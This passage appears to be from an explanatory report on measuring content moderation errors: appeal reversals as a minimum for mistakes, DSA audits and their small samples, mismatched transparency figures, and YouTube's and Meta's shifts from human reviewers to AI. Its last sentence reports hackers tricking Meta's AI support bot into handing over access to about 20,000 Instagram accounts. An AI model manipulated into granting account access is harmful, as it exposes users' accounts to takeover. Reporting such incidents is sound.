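The correction works only if the platform knows *f* very precisely. If specialists check 3,000 harmless items and the model gets them all right, *f* could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, enough to double the measured prevalence in this example. Pinterest doesn't normally apply the correction and instead monitors the model's error rates over time. The same mistakes by human labelers would distort the result just as much. Dobi and colleagues also found that day-to-day changes in many policy areas came more from label quality and shifts in topic, which larger samples don't fix, than from random sampling variation.

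If the auditors and the classifier misread a rule in the same way, the audit will count the resulting errors as correct decisions.

### Should regulators judge the system or the post?

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, has argued influentially for overseeing moderation through statistics and system design. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argued that mistakes are inevitable at this scale, so platforms and lawmakers must choose which kinds of mistakes they prefer. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticized the common picture of moderation as a series of small court cases, arguing that appeals come after the damage, help only those who complain, and don't change the earlier choices about thresholds, staffing and ranking that determine most outcomes. She proposed that regulators require platforms to produce annual moderation plans and to separate the staff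 who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying.

The numbers largely support her argument. The Oversight Board rules on only a tiny fraction of the cases that users submit, while a small change in a threshold can affect millions of posts. EU law has also moved in this direction. The DSA mostly covers processes and design, but its reporting templates now include fields for the precision and recall of platforms' automated removals and for the method behind the figures. Wei and colleagues connect the two measures to fundamental rights, since low precision means too much interference with free expression and low recall leaves people exposed to discriminatory abuse. Publishing both would show how a platform has balanced them.

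But a precision of 99% doesn't help someone who has wrongly lost an account and needs a decision on their own case. Statistics also can't settle whether a rule is fair, since a classifier may apply an unjust rule with perfect precision. Douek's argument is therefore stronger as a case for adding oversight of the system than for giving up individual appeals.

Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar of platform law and former Google lawyer, warns in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that laws built around audits and standardized reports encourage platforms to run moderation like a bank's compliance department. Auditors need results they can compare, so platforms have a reason to favor uniform rules and decisions that are easy to count. Judgments that depend on context are harder to defend to an auditor, even when they are right.

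YouTube's stricter gambling policy made its violative view rate worse, so a manager whose bonus depended on that rate would have had a reason to oppose the change. View-based measures also give almost no weight to a threat that only its target reads. There is no evidence that YouTube or Meta set its rules to improve these numbers, and YouTube tightened its policy anyway. Keller's concern is most serious when a regulator or manager turns one figure into a target. It applies less to an internal audit in which people read the sampled cases and ask why the system got them wrong, because they can notice problems that no published measure covers.

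### Random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, provides a rare test of whether random quality checks improve decisions. For years the Board randomly selected 5 to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for quality review. A court can send the Board's decisions back for reconsideration (a remand). Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus (2019) compared the later outcomes of cases, and Agarwal and colleagues summarize the main finding as quality review having no appreciable effect on remands.

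Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. If the review had caught the errors that led to remands, fewer of the reviewed cases should have been remanded.

In addition to counting errors, the reviewers wrote to the judge when they found a legal mistake, and the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. According to the study, the program failed because the Board also used it to report its own accuracy. Each additional error the reviewers flagged would have made the Board look worse, so seeking a high accuracy score conflicted with fixing decisions. This is close to the problem Keller describes.

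The comparison can't rule out every benefit. If judges learned from the reviewers' comments and wrote better opinions in all their cases, the reviewed and unreviewed groups would both have improved, and the study would have shown no difference. Legal opinions are also much longer and more complicated than most moderation decisions. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a quality program works just because it checks cases at random.

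Pinterest ties its measurements more directly to action. With between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, it can typically detect a weekly change of 5 to 6.5% in prevalence. A larger shift automatically alerts an employee on call, but the alert doesn't require the employee to act. A platform could go further by setting an error budget, the error rate it considers acceptable, and deciding in advance what it will do if an audit shows that the system has exceeded it. With a budget of 1.5%, the audit that found 30 errors in 1,000 would justify action, because even the low end of its range is 1.9%. The platform might then have to stop the classifier from removing posts on its own until a new sample showed the problem was fixed. With a budget of 3%, the same audit would be inconclusive, and the platform would need a larger sample.

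## What appeals and outside auditors reveal about errors

A platform with an error budget can sometimes learn from user appeals, without drawing a sample, that it has exceeded the budget. When the platform restores a post on appeal under the same rules, it admits a mistake. The number of these reversals is therefore a minimum for the total number of mistakes.

### Why appeals set only a minimum

Suppose a platform removes a million posts in a month, 30,000 (3%) of them wrongly. Many of the wronged users don't appeal, while some users who did break the rules do. The two cases in the table differ only in how many wronged users appeal. In both, 2% of the users whose posts broke the rules appeal, and the platform decides every appeal correctly.

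| | 20% of wronged users appeal | 40% of wronged users appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Successful appeals | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Rejected appeals | 19,400 | 19,400 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 24% | 38% |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The true error rate is 3% in both cases, and none of the percentages in the last two rows is a good estimate of it. If the platform made its appeal button easier to find, both percentages could rise even though moderation hadn't changed. To calculate the true rate, the platform would have to know how many wronged users never appealed, which it can learn only by checking removals that nobody contested.

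The number of reversals is still informative, because it stays below 30,000 in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues write this as

*R* ≤ *F*

where *R* is the number of removals that the platform reversed on appeal and *F* is the unknown number of wrongful removals. The people who appeal don't have to be typical. If few of them come forward, *R* falls further below *F*, but it can't rise above it.

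The inequality requires that each reversal concern one of the million removals and that each removal count only once. A post that the platform removed in June and restored in July therefore belongs in June's count. The second reviewer must also use the same evidence, rules and standard as the first. If a platform restores a photo because a user explains that it shows a medical procedure, the reversal doesn't count, since the removal may have been right given the information then available. This excludes some of the most useful appeals, including those in which users add the written context that the Oversight Board wants platforms to accept.

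Finally, the platform has to be right when it admits a mistake. Since reviewers also make errors in users' favor, and platforms sometimes restore posts as a goodwill gesture, Agarwal and colleagues add a correction:

*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*

Here *ε* is the share of counted reversals that aren't admissions of error. "Wrong" means wrong under the platform's own rules, so the minimum doesn't depend on whether those rules are fair.

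### 47,000 reversals in a million removals

In the paper's main example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. It had declared in advance an error budget of 3% for these decisions, which allows 30,000 wrongful removals, so it missed its target.

The platform could reply that some of the 47,000 posts really did break the rules and that it restored them by mistake. But this would have to be true of more than 17,000 of them to bring the genuine errors below 30,000. The finding therefore survives unless over 36.2% of the granted appeals were themselves mistaken. In general, the break-even value is

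*ε* = 1 − *b* × *D* / *R*

where *b* is the error budget and *D* is the number of removals.

Agarwal and colleagues think the margin is usually wide enough for a platform to act without measuring *ε*. That may be too optimistic. In the first column of the table, users contested 6,000 wrongful removals and 19,400 correct ones. If the appeal reviewers were right 80% of the time, they would restore 4,800 wrongly removed posts and 3,880 correctly removed ones, so about 45% of the granted appeals would be mistaken. If they were right 90% of the time, about 26% would be. A platform can measure these mistakes by having reviewers decide a sample of granted appeals again without knowing the first outcome. This seems worth doing before anyone relies on a result like the one in the example.

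Users in the EU have six months to complain, but the check might alert a platform with serious problems sooner. A platform heading for 47,000 reversals will pass 30,000 when about 64% of them have come in, and one heading for 150,000 will pass it at 20%.

The same reasoning sets a maximum for recall. Suppose the platform also left up 140,000 posts and removed them only after users reported them. Even if all of its million other removals were correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%, and could not have met a recall target of 95%. This conclusion holds only if the million includes every correct removal of that kind of content. If another team at the company had correctly removed two million more, the maximum would be 95.5%, and the platform could have met the target.

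All of this is theoretical. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the method on records from Meta or any other platform, so it's unclear how often it would find anything.

### When the check finds nothing

Suppose the platform reverses only 10,000 of its million removals. That is 1%, well within the 3% budget, but the removals that nobody successfully appealed could contain almost no mistakes or 200,000. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to describe this result as "no contradiction detected", because it isn't evidence that moderation is good.

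Sometimes the check couldn't have found a problem. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed 2% of removals, so the platform would stay within a 3% budget for reversals even if every removal were wrong. The paper recommends labeling such cases uninformative, using a cutoff that the platform chooses before looking at the data.

A platform can also pass the check by granting fewer appeals. Suppose reviewers would have reversed 47,000 removals, but managers tell them to be stricter and they reverse only 27,000. The share reversed drops from 4.7% to 2.7%, which is within the budget, but moderation hasn't improved and 20,000 more posts stay down. A fall in reversals therefore needs an explanation before anyone treats it as progress.

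Appeals also protect users unevenly. Mistakes that affect people who rarely appeal, perhaps because the form isn't in their language, are the least likely to be counted.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

A platform could compare its reversals with the result of a sampling audit instead of a target, but Agarwal and colleagues, who say they built this check first, prove that it doesn't work as a test of quality. In the earlier audit example, the upper end of the confidence interval was about 41,000 wrongful removals in a million. If users had won 47,000 appeals, the comparison would seem to indicate a problem with moderation quality.

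The true number of wrongful removals is at least as large as the number of genuine reversals. If there are more reversals than the audit's upper limit, the true number must also be above that limit, so the audit's range missed it. With a sound audit and a 95% interval, this happens at most about 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the moderation is. A reversal count above the limit therefore means that the audit drew an unlucky sample or that something is wrong with the measurements.

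Suppose the error rate among removals rises from 3% to 15%. A sound audit of 1,000 removals would find about 150 errors, and the upper limit of its estimate would rise to roughly 172,000 wrongful removals per million. Reversals on appeal would probably rise too, but they couldn't exceed the 150,000 wrongful removals, so they would stay below the audit's upper limit and trigger no alarm. A fixed error budget of 3% would reveal the decline in accuracy once reversals passed 30,000 per million removals.

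The comparison is still a good way to find faulty records. According to the paper, the most likely cause of an alarm is that the appeals log and the audit cover different sets of decisions. For example, the log might include restorations made after engineers withdrew a faulty classifier, while the audit covers only removals by a different classifier. If the platform can't reconcile the two, it can't be sure which decisions its published precision applies to.

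### Errors that the auditor shares

Appeals and audits can miss the same mistakes because the people who do this work usually share the system's rulebook, training and tools. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 50,000 posts in a million, and 30,000 of them are news reports that its staff have learned to treat as terrorist propaganda. Internal auditors would count only the other 20,000 and report an error rate of about 2%. Appeal reviewers would also turn the journalists down, so the low reversal rate would seem to confirm the auditors' figure.

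Something like this happened on a small scale with the Indian newspaper's report about the Taliban. The appeal reviewer repeated the first reviewer's mistake, so Meta's count of reversals would not have included it if the Oversight Board hadn't taken the case.

Another version of the problem arises when engineers tune a classifier on the cases that auditors use to test it. The classifier then does well on the test but may not improve elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a more varied group of reviewers, replacing test cases regularly and adding deliberately difficult ones, but they don't expect these steps to eliminate shared errors. People outside the company have a better chance of noticing those errors. EU law gives this role to independent dispute bodies and auditors, though both depend on what platforms let them see.

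### 165 million appeals in the EU

In the first two years of the DSA, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most of these reversals probably involved decisions made under the platforms' own rules, which accounted for 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025.

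Users chose which decisions to appeal, so the 30% reversal rate isn't the platforms' overall error rate. If users appealed one decision in ten, 50 million reversals would imply an error rate of at least 3%. If they appealed one in 50, the minimum would be 0.6%. The Commission's announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions, and even if it did, the result would be an average over very different platforms. A platform that makes many mistakes but rejects most appeals could also look the same in these figures as one that makes few mistakes.

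Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Far fewer people use this route, so these cases are even less typical.

The largest recent set of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe, one of these settlement bodies. It is free for users, and its staff judge whether a platform followed its own rules. Its *Transparency Report, April 2025 to March 2026* breaks down the 10,285 decisions as follows.

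| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Centre saw the content and disagreed | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre reports that it disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it saw the content (1,714 of 2,907). Including default decisions would raise the figure to 88%, but that would mostly measure how often platforms failed to send material.

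Even the 59% depends heavily on who brought the cases. About half of the 2,907 cases were about posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those. Three civil society groups that track hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases. One of these, the nonprofit Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist content on Instagram during or after a Champions League match in March 2026. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report, and it disagreed with Meta in all 20. The group had looked for comments that broke the rules and were still online, so this result doesn't show how often Instagram's decisions about racist comments are wrong.

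Selective cases can still show where a platform has a problem. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its disputes, nearly all of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had not assessed. This result would be a good reason to draw a random sample in Slovak, since it doesn't show how much Slovak hate speech platforms miss.

The Centre's decisions aren't binding. It told platforms about more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The Centre's disagreements therefore can't simply be added to *R*, which counts mistakes that platforms admit. Agarwal and colleagues read reversals by outside bodies as evidence that platforms also uphold some decisions they should have reversed, which would make *R* too low.

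### Suspended accounts that nobody could review

The Centre asks the platform for the content in every eligible dispute. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may rule in the user's favor by default. When a post is still online, staff can open the user's link instead, so only about a third of decisions on those posts were defaults, compared with about two-thirds for removed posts.

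The Centre decided fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts after seeing the content. Meta was responsible for most of the gap, supplying content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension. It reports that they sometimes say they can't find the post, although the user has supplied the agreed details, and sometimes send only the text of the user's profile.

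In the suspension cases it could examine, the Centre disagreed with the platform 35% of the time. Applying this rate to the rest would be risky, because platforms determine which cases the Centre can see, and those may not be typical. For example, if the Centre examined 150 of 5,000 disputed suspensions and found about 52 wrongful, the share of wrongful suspensions among all 5,000 could be anywhere from about 1%, if all the unexamined ones were justified, to about 98%, if none were.

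These disputes could have provided independent evidence on whether Meta wrongly banned large numbers of people in 2025, as tens of thousands of users claimed. But most of the users received a default decision in their favor that Meta didn't have to follow. The Centre says it hears from frustrated users every week. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are now working on common standards for sharing content.

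### What EU auditors sample

Critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations, as Zornetta (2026) notes, and outsiders had little means of verifying them. The DSA therefore requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results. EY, KPMG and Deloitte conducted 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

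These audits mostly test whether a platform has the procedures the law requires. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compares the sampling methods in the first reports. EY, which audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, typically checked 25 items from groups of more than 250. For smaller groups it checked 10%, with a minimum of five. If it found a problem among the 25, it tested at least 15 more.

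Twenty-five items are enough to find a procedure that often fails, but not one that fails occasionally. If 3% of a platform's decisions were wrong, a random sample of 25 would have a 47% chance of containing no errors. After 25 correct items in a row, the error rate could still be about 11%. To rule out an error rate of 5%, the margin of error in Snapchat's audit, an auditor would need 59 correct items in a row.

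Small samples are reasonable for some audit questions. In one test, EY checked a notice submitted to Facebook and confirmed that the sender received an automatic receipt. If software sends all receipts the same way, a few checks may be enough. Judgments about hate speech vary far more from case to case, so a sample of 25 would reveal very little about decisions in 24 official languages.

Other auditors explained less. KPMG took larger random samples where it saw more risk, but gave little detail. Deloitte combined statistical samples with its own judgment and didn't specify which mathematical models it used to set sample sizes. In BDO's (2025) audit of X, the appendix on test procedures and sampling takes up one page of 86.

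A favorable opinion also doesn't mean the auditor found a platform's classifiers accurate. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that EY expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements.

Holznagel also criticizes the standards that auditors used. EY agreed with Meta not to offer legal interpretations, and it often tested Facebook against the wording of the law or Meta's own definitions. For example, Facebook defines a timely decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. An auditor can check whether Facebook meets that deadline, but someone also has to ask whether the deadline is short enough. Holznagel would like auditors to do much more hands-on testing, such as sending platforms many notices and recording what happens. Like planted test items, these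 notices would produce evidence that doesn't come from the platform's own files.

### Conclusions that auditors withheld

For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating. These included rules on the complaint system and on the public database of moderation decisions, so the audit left out the records that outsiders most need for checking errors. EY argued that the Commission might have important evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that the law contains no such exception and that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. EY's concern is a reason for cautious wording, but it could still have reported what its own tests found.

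X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating, some of them negative. For example, it found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation and moderation systems contributed to risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those risks, citing the investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audit system.

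Platforms select their own auditors, so an auditor that criticizes a platform may lose a client. Of the 19 companies that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had switched auditors. A switch isn't suspicious in itself, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically.

Overall trends in audit opinions are hard to interpret. KPMG, one of the firms that conduct these audits, reports that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6% (KPMG, 2026). Platforms may have improved, but the published shares of positive, qualified and negative opinions add up to 100% in both years, so they apparently leave out cases where the auditor withheld a conclusion. If an auditor gives no opinion where it previously gave a negative one, the negative share falls even if the platform hasn't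 changed.

The 2026 reports have since come out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of the documents that AI assistants can search, with page references to the originals. The library should make it easier to trace what each auditor tested and left out from year to year.

### Two records of the same decisions

Researchers can compare platforms' transparency reports with their entries in the EU's public database without an auditor's access, and some mismatches are far larger than the one at TikTok mentioned earlier. The table shows how many actions platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules in the second half of 2025, as compiled by Trujillo and colleagues.

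| Platform | Transparency report | Public database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| YouTube, user content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.3 million | 49.0 million |

YouTube's report and its database entries differ by less than 2% on advertisements, but the report lists about 176 times as many actions on user content as the database does. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that some platforms prepare their reports and database entries through partly separate processes. X is another likely example, because its transparency report was among the best of the eight they examined and its database entries were the worst.

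Mismatches like these can make an error rate meaningless, because nobody knows which total to divide by. If YouTube had reversed 100,000 decisions on user content, that would be 0.3% of the actions in its report or 59% of those in the database. The mismatches don't show that the platforms made bad moderation decisions.

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found similar problems in Instagram's earlier reports. One listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the database had 12.6 million for the same period. For the next period, the report listed 18.5 million and the database had 23.7 million. In Instagram's first report, the named categories of removed content covered only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals. Spam may explain much of the rest, since the next report added a spam category with 29.6 million removals, but readers of the first report couldn't have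 known that.

Platforms sometimes disclose that their figures cover different things. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) explains that, in some situations, the company couldn't separate Instagram's data from the rest. If the count of reversals covered both Facebook and Instagram but the count of removals covered only Instagram, dividing reversals by removals would overstate the share of Instagram removals that were reversed.

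### Three meanings of "accuracy"

EU rules require platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but don't specify what to calculate it from. Agarwal and colleagues identify three options under the current wording: a platform can report the share of decisions it didn't reverse on appeal, have people recheck a random sample, or describe the system's accuracy in words, without a number.

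Suppose a platform makes a million removals, 30,000 of them wrong, and reverses 10,000 on appeal. If only the reversals count as errors, its accuracy is 99%. A good random sample of the removals would put it at about 97%. In a written description, the platform might say only that the system is highly reliable. If the platform then granted half as many appeals, the appeals-based figure would rise to 99.5% even though the removals hadn't changed.

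Differences in wording have made published figures hard to compare. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn noticed that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an "error rate" of 1.4%. An overturn rate depends on which decisions get a second review, and it can be high because a platform corrects many of its errors, so Instagram didn't necessarily make six times as many mistakes.

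An accuracy figure based on appeals can't be checked against appeals, because both come from the same records. A random sample gives an independent figure, though it costs more. The current templates require platforms to explain their method, so readers should at least be able to tell whether a figure comes from appeals or from a random sample.

The templates don't require a platform to say in advance what error rate it would accept, so the minimum error rate found through appeals can't be compared with a stated limit. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish targets for precision and recall before each period, along with the number of reversals and the exact set of decisions that the targets cover. Because a platform might choose an easy target, they suggest requiring it to publish the one its managers actually use.

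Even a realistic error target might be too loose for a count of successful appeals to reveal many violations. Meta reports precision of around 91% on Facebook, so a realistic target would allow about 9% of removals to be mistaken. Users would have to win more than 90,000 appeals per million removals before anyone could tell from the reversals that Facebook had exceeded that target.

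## What happened when platforms cut human review

Large platforms have cut human review sharply at least twice, and each time outsiders could compare the results with what came before. In spring 2020, the pandemic left YouTube without many of its reviewers. In 2025 and 2026, Meta and TikTok chose to give more of their reviewers' work to AI. Both episodes are natural experiments, since they changed who made the decisions without anyone having designed a study. Other things changed at the same time, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the cuts in human review.

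### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos and sends them to people for a decision. In March 2020 the company began sending reviewers home. Barker and Murphy of the Financial Times, quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), reported that the whole team had 10,000 people and that some had gone offline.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's decision to let software remove videos that no person had seen, knowing that some of them would be harmless. The alternative was to limit removals to what its reduced staff could check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

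| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removals and the 161,000 reinstatements come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the exact appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline. Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, but only the lower figure fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

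Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that appeals had doubled. Removals had also doubled, so the share that creators appealed stayed just under 3%. But half of the appeals now succeeded, up from about a quarter, so reinstatements roughly quadrupled.

The true number of mistakes was probably much higher than the number of reversals. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the software removed just one million videos in the second quarter that reviewers would have cleared, appeals restored at most about one in six of them. Creators also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for most videos it removed without human review.

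YouTube lowered its threshold for removing videos at the same time as it lost its reviewers. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted more mistakes to catch more violations, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. With a higher threshold, the same software would have wrongly removed fewer videos and missed more harmful ones. The pandemic probably also changed what people uploaded, and the first quarter already included the first weeks of the new arrangement. We therefore can't say how much of the rise in reinstatements came from losing reviewers.

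Removal counts also don't measure how much harm YouTube prevented. To assess that, outsiders would have needed the violative view rate, which YouTube didn't publish until 2021.

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, had told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as people, according to Tubefilter. In YouGov's summary, he explained that computers lack the human ability to understand cultural context and nuance. YouTube said it would send the returning reviewers where they could make the most difference.

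The episode is good evidence that reviewers were preventing many wrongful removals in 2020. It is much weaker evidence about the language models platforms use now, which can take in more context than YouTube's software could then.

### Meta removes less in 2025

Five years later, Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* called the January 2025 changes the company's most significant changes to moderation since the aftermath of the 2016 election. The best-known change ended fact-checking, but only in the United States. Meta's UK policy director, Rebecca Stimson, told MPs in March 2026 that its fact-checkers were still working elsewhere, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026).

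The changes to automated removal probably affected more posts. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. It decided to focus its automated searches on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, and to wait for a user report before acting on milder violations. It also raised the confidence threshold for automated removals and began using language models to double-check some removals.

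Meta then reported that mistakes in the US fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It also reported small rises in the prevalence of bullying and violent content on Facebook.

A platform can make fewer mistakes without improving its judgment if it removes fewer posts. If it removes a million posts and 150,000 of the removals are wrong, then raises its threshold and removes 500,000 with 75,000 wrong, it has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, shows whether judgment has improved. Meta's January estimate implies a precision of 80 to 90%, and it later reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Precision appears to have improved, but the first figure was a loose estimate, and the earlier and later figures may not cover the same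 kinds of removal.

In 2025 Meta also began using language models to decide which posts its reviewers would see. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) quotes the company saying that the models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". The models also took posts out of the review queue when Meta was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules. This gives reviewers more time for doubtful posts, but Meta can find violations the models missed only by sampling the posts they cleared.

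### The plan for AI-first enforcement

In March 2026 Meta said it would go much further, deploying more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and relying less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). These vendors include Accenture, which has supplied human moderators for years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The new systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and moderation of subjects such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods.

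According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and moves to "AI-first enforcement" only once the system has consistently beaten current methods in all of its tests. People still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as reports to the police and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can still appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta doesn't promise in the document that a person will decide the appeal.

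Some early results were impressive. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also described an attempted account takeover that the AI recognized from a combination of a new location, a changed password and profile edits, none of which would have looked wrong to a reviewer on its own.

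These examples come mostly from fraud, impersonation and solicitation, where the evidence often lies in patterns across many accounts, which gives machines an advantage. They don't show that the systems can tell a threat from political rhetoric. Meta said the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but gave no accuracy figures for any language.

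Aswad, Carozza and the Oversight Board's other co-chairs responded within days in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and offered to assess the systems independently.

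By June, the Financial Times had reported that language models had replaced about half of human review requests at Meta. Secondhand accounts of the story differ on the timing and on the scope of Meta's target. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement to 2025 and says Meta aimed to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes 50% as the current level and 90% as the goal for review tasks in general. If the earlier date is right, much of the change came before Meta announced its plan and the conditions attached to it.

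The 90% in Hutchinson's headline refers to staff, but the goal he describes is a share of tasks. The two percentages could differ widely, because the remaining cases would be the hardest and slowest. These requests are the ones older software had not already decided. As a rough guide, automation already accounted for 81% of Facebook's removals in the EU in early 2025. If people handled all of the other 19%, halving their share would leave them with about one removal in ten, and cutting it by 90% would leave them with about one in fifty.

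The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model may not hold for another, so Meta would need to repeat its tests before relying on Muse Spark.

### Meta's test results and its employees' complaints

Meta's main evidence for the new systems is that, in its latest tests, they made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers correctly removed 1,000 posts and wrongly removed 100, then on these figures the AI would correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87, raising precision from about 91% to 93%. The gain is modest, but a platform couldn't get it just by changing a model's threshold for removing posts. If the tests are sound, the models are better than people on average. That would be progress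 since Tonneau and colleagues' test on tweets, in which no classifier combined high precision with high recall.

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were trying to moderate enormous platforms, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said users found it harder to get mistakes fixed, even when they knew someone at the company. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. An insider had already told the Financial Times that there wasn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout.

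The extent of the cuts is unclear. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were left with half or two-thirds of their staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the news site bdnews24, says layoffs had cut some teams by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would have 15 to 20 people left by the first account and 10 to 15 by the second.

The bdnews24 article also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The rise deserves investigation, but the count depends on which users know about the group and contact it.

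Meta denied that politics influenced its enforcement, and repeated the 13% and 10% figures. Its averages and the employees' complaints can both be true. In the invented example below, reviewers make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language. The AI makes fewer mistakes than they do in widely used languages and many more in the rest.

| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
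| Widely used languages | 95,000 | 9,500 (10%) | 7,700 (8.1%) |
| Other languages | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but speakers of the less common languages see twice as many. An employee who handles complaints in one of those languages would reasonably conclude that the system was failing.

Averages can hide a change in severity in the same way. If an AI wrongly removes 1,800 fewer comments as spam but wrongly disables 500 more accounts, the total number of mistakes falls by 1,300, but most people would consider the outcome worse.

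It's also possible that the AI does badly in small languages but still better than the human review that came before. Meta had only one reviewer for Maltese in early 2025, so employees who compare the AI with a competent Maltese speaker are holding it to a higher standard than Maltese users had.

Some of what employees described may have little to do with model quality. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs across the company in May, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. If the people who used to correct mistakes have left, users will wait longer for help even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Automated help also brought a new risk. In March, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that explains removals and appeal options. Hutchinson reported that hackers later tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

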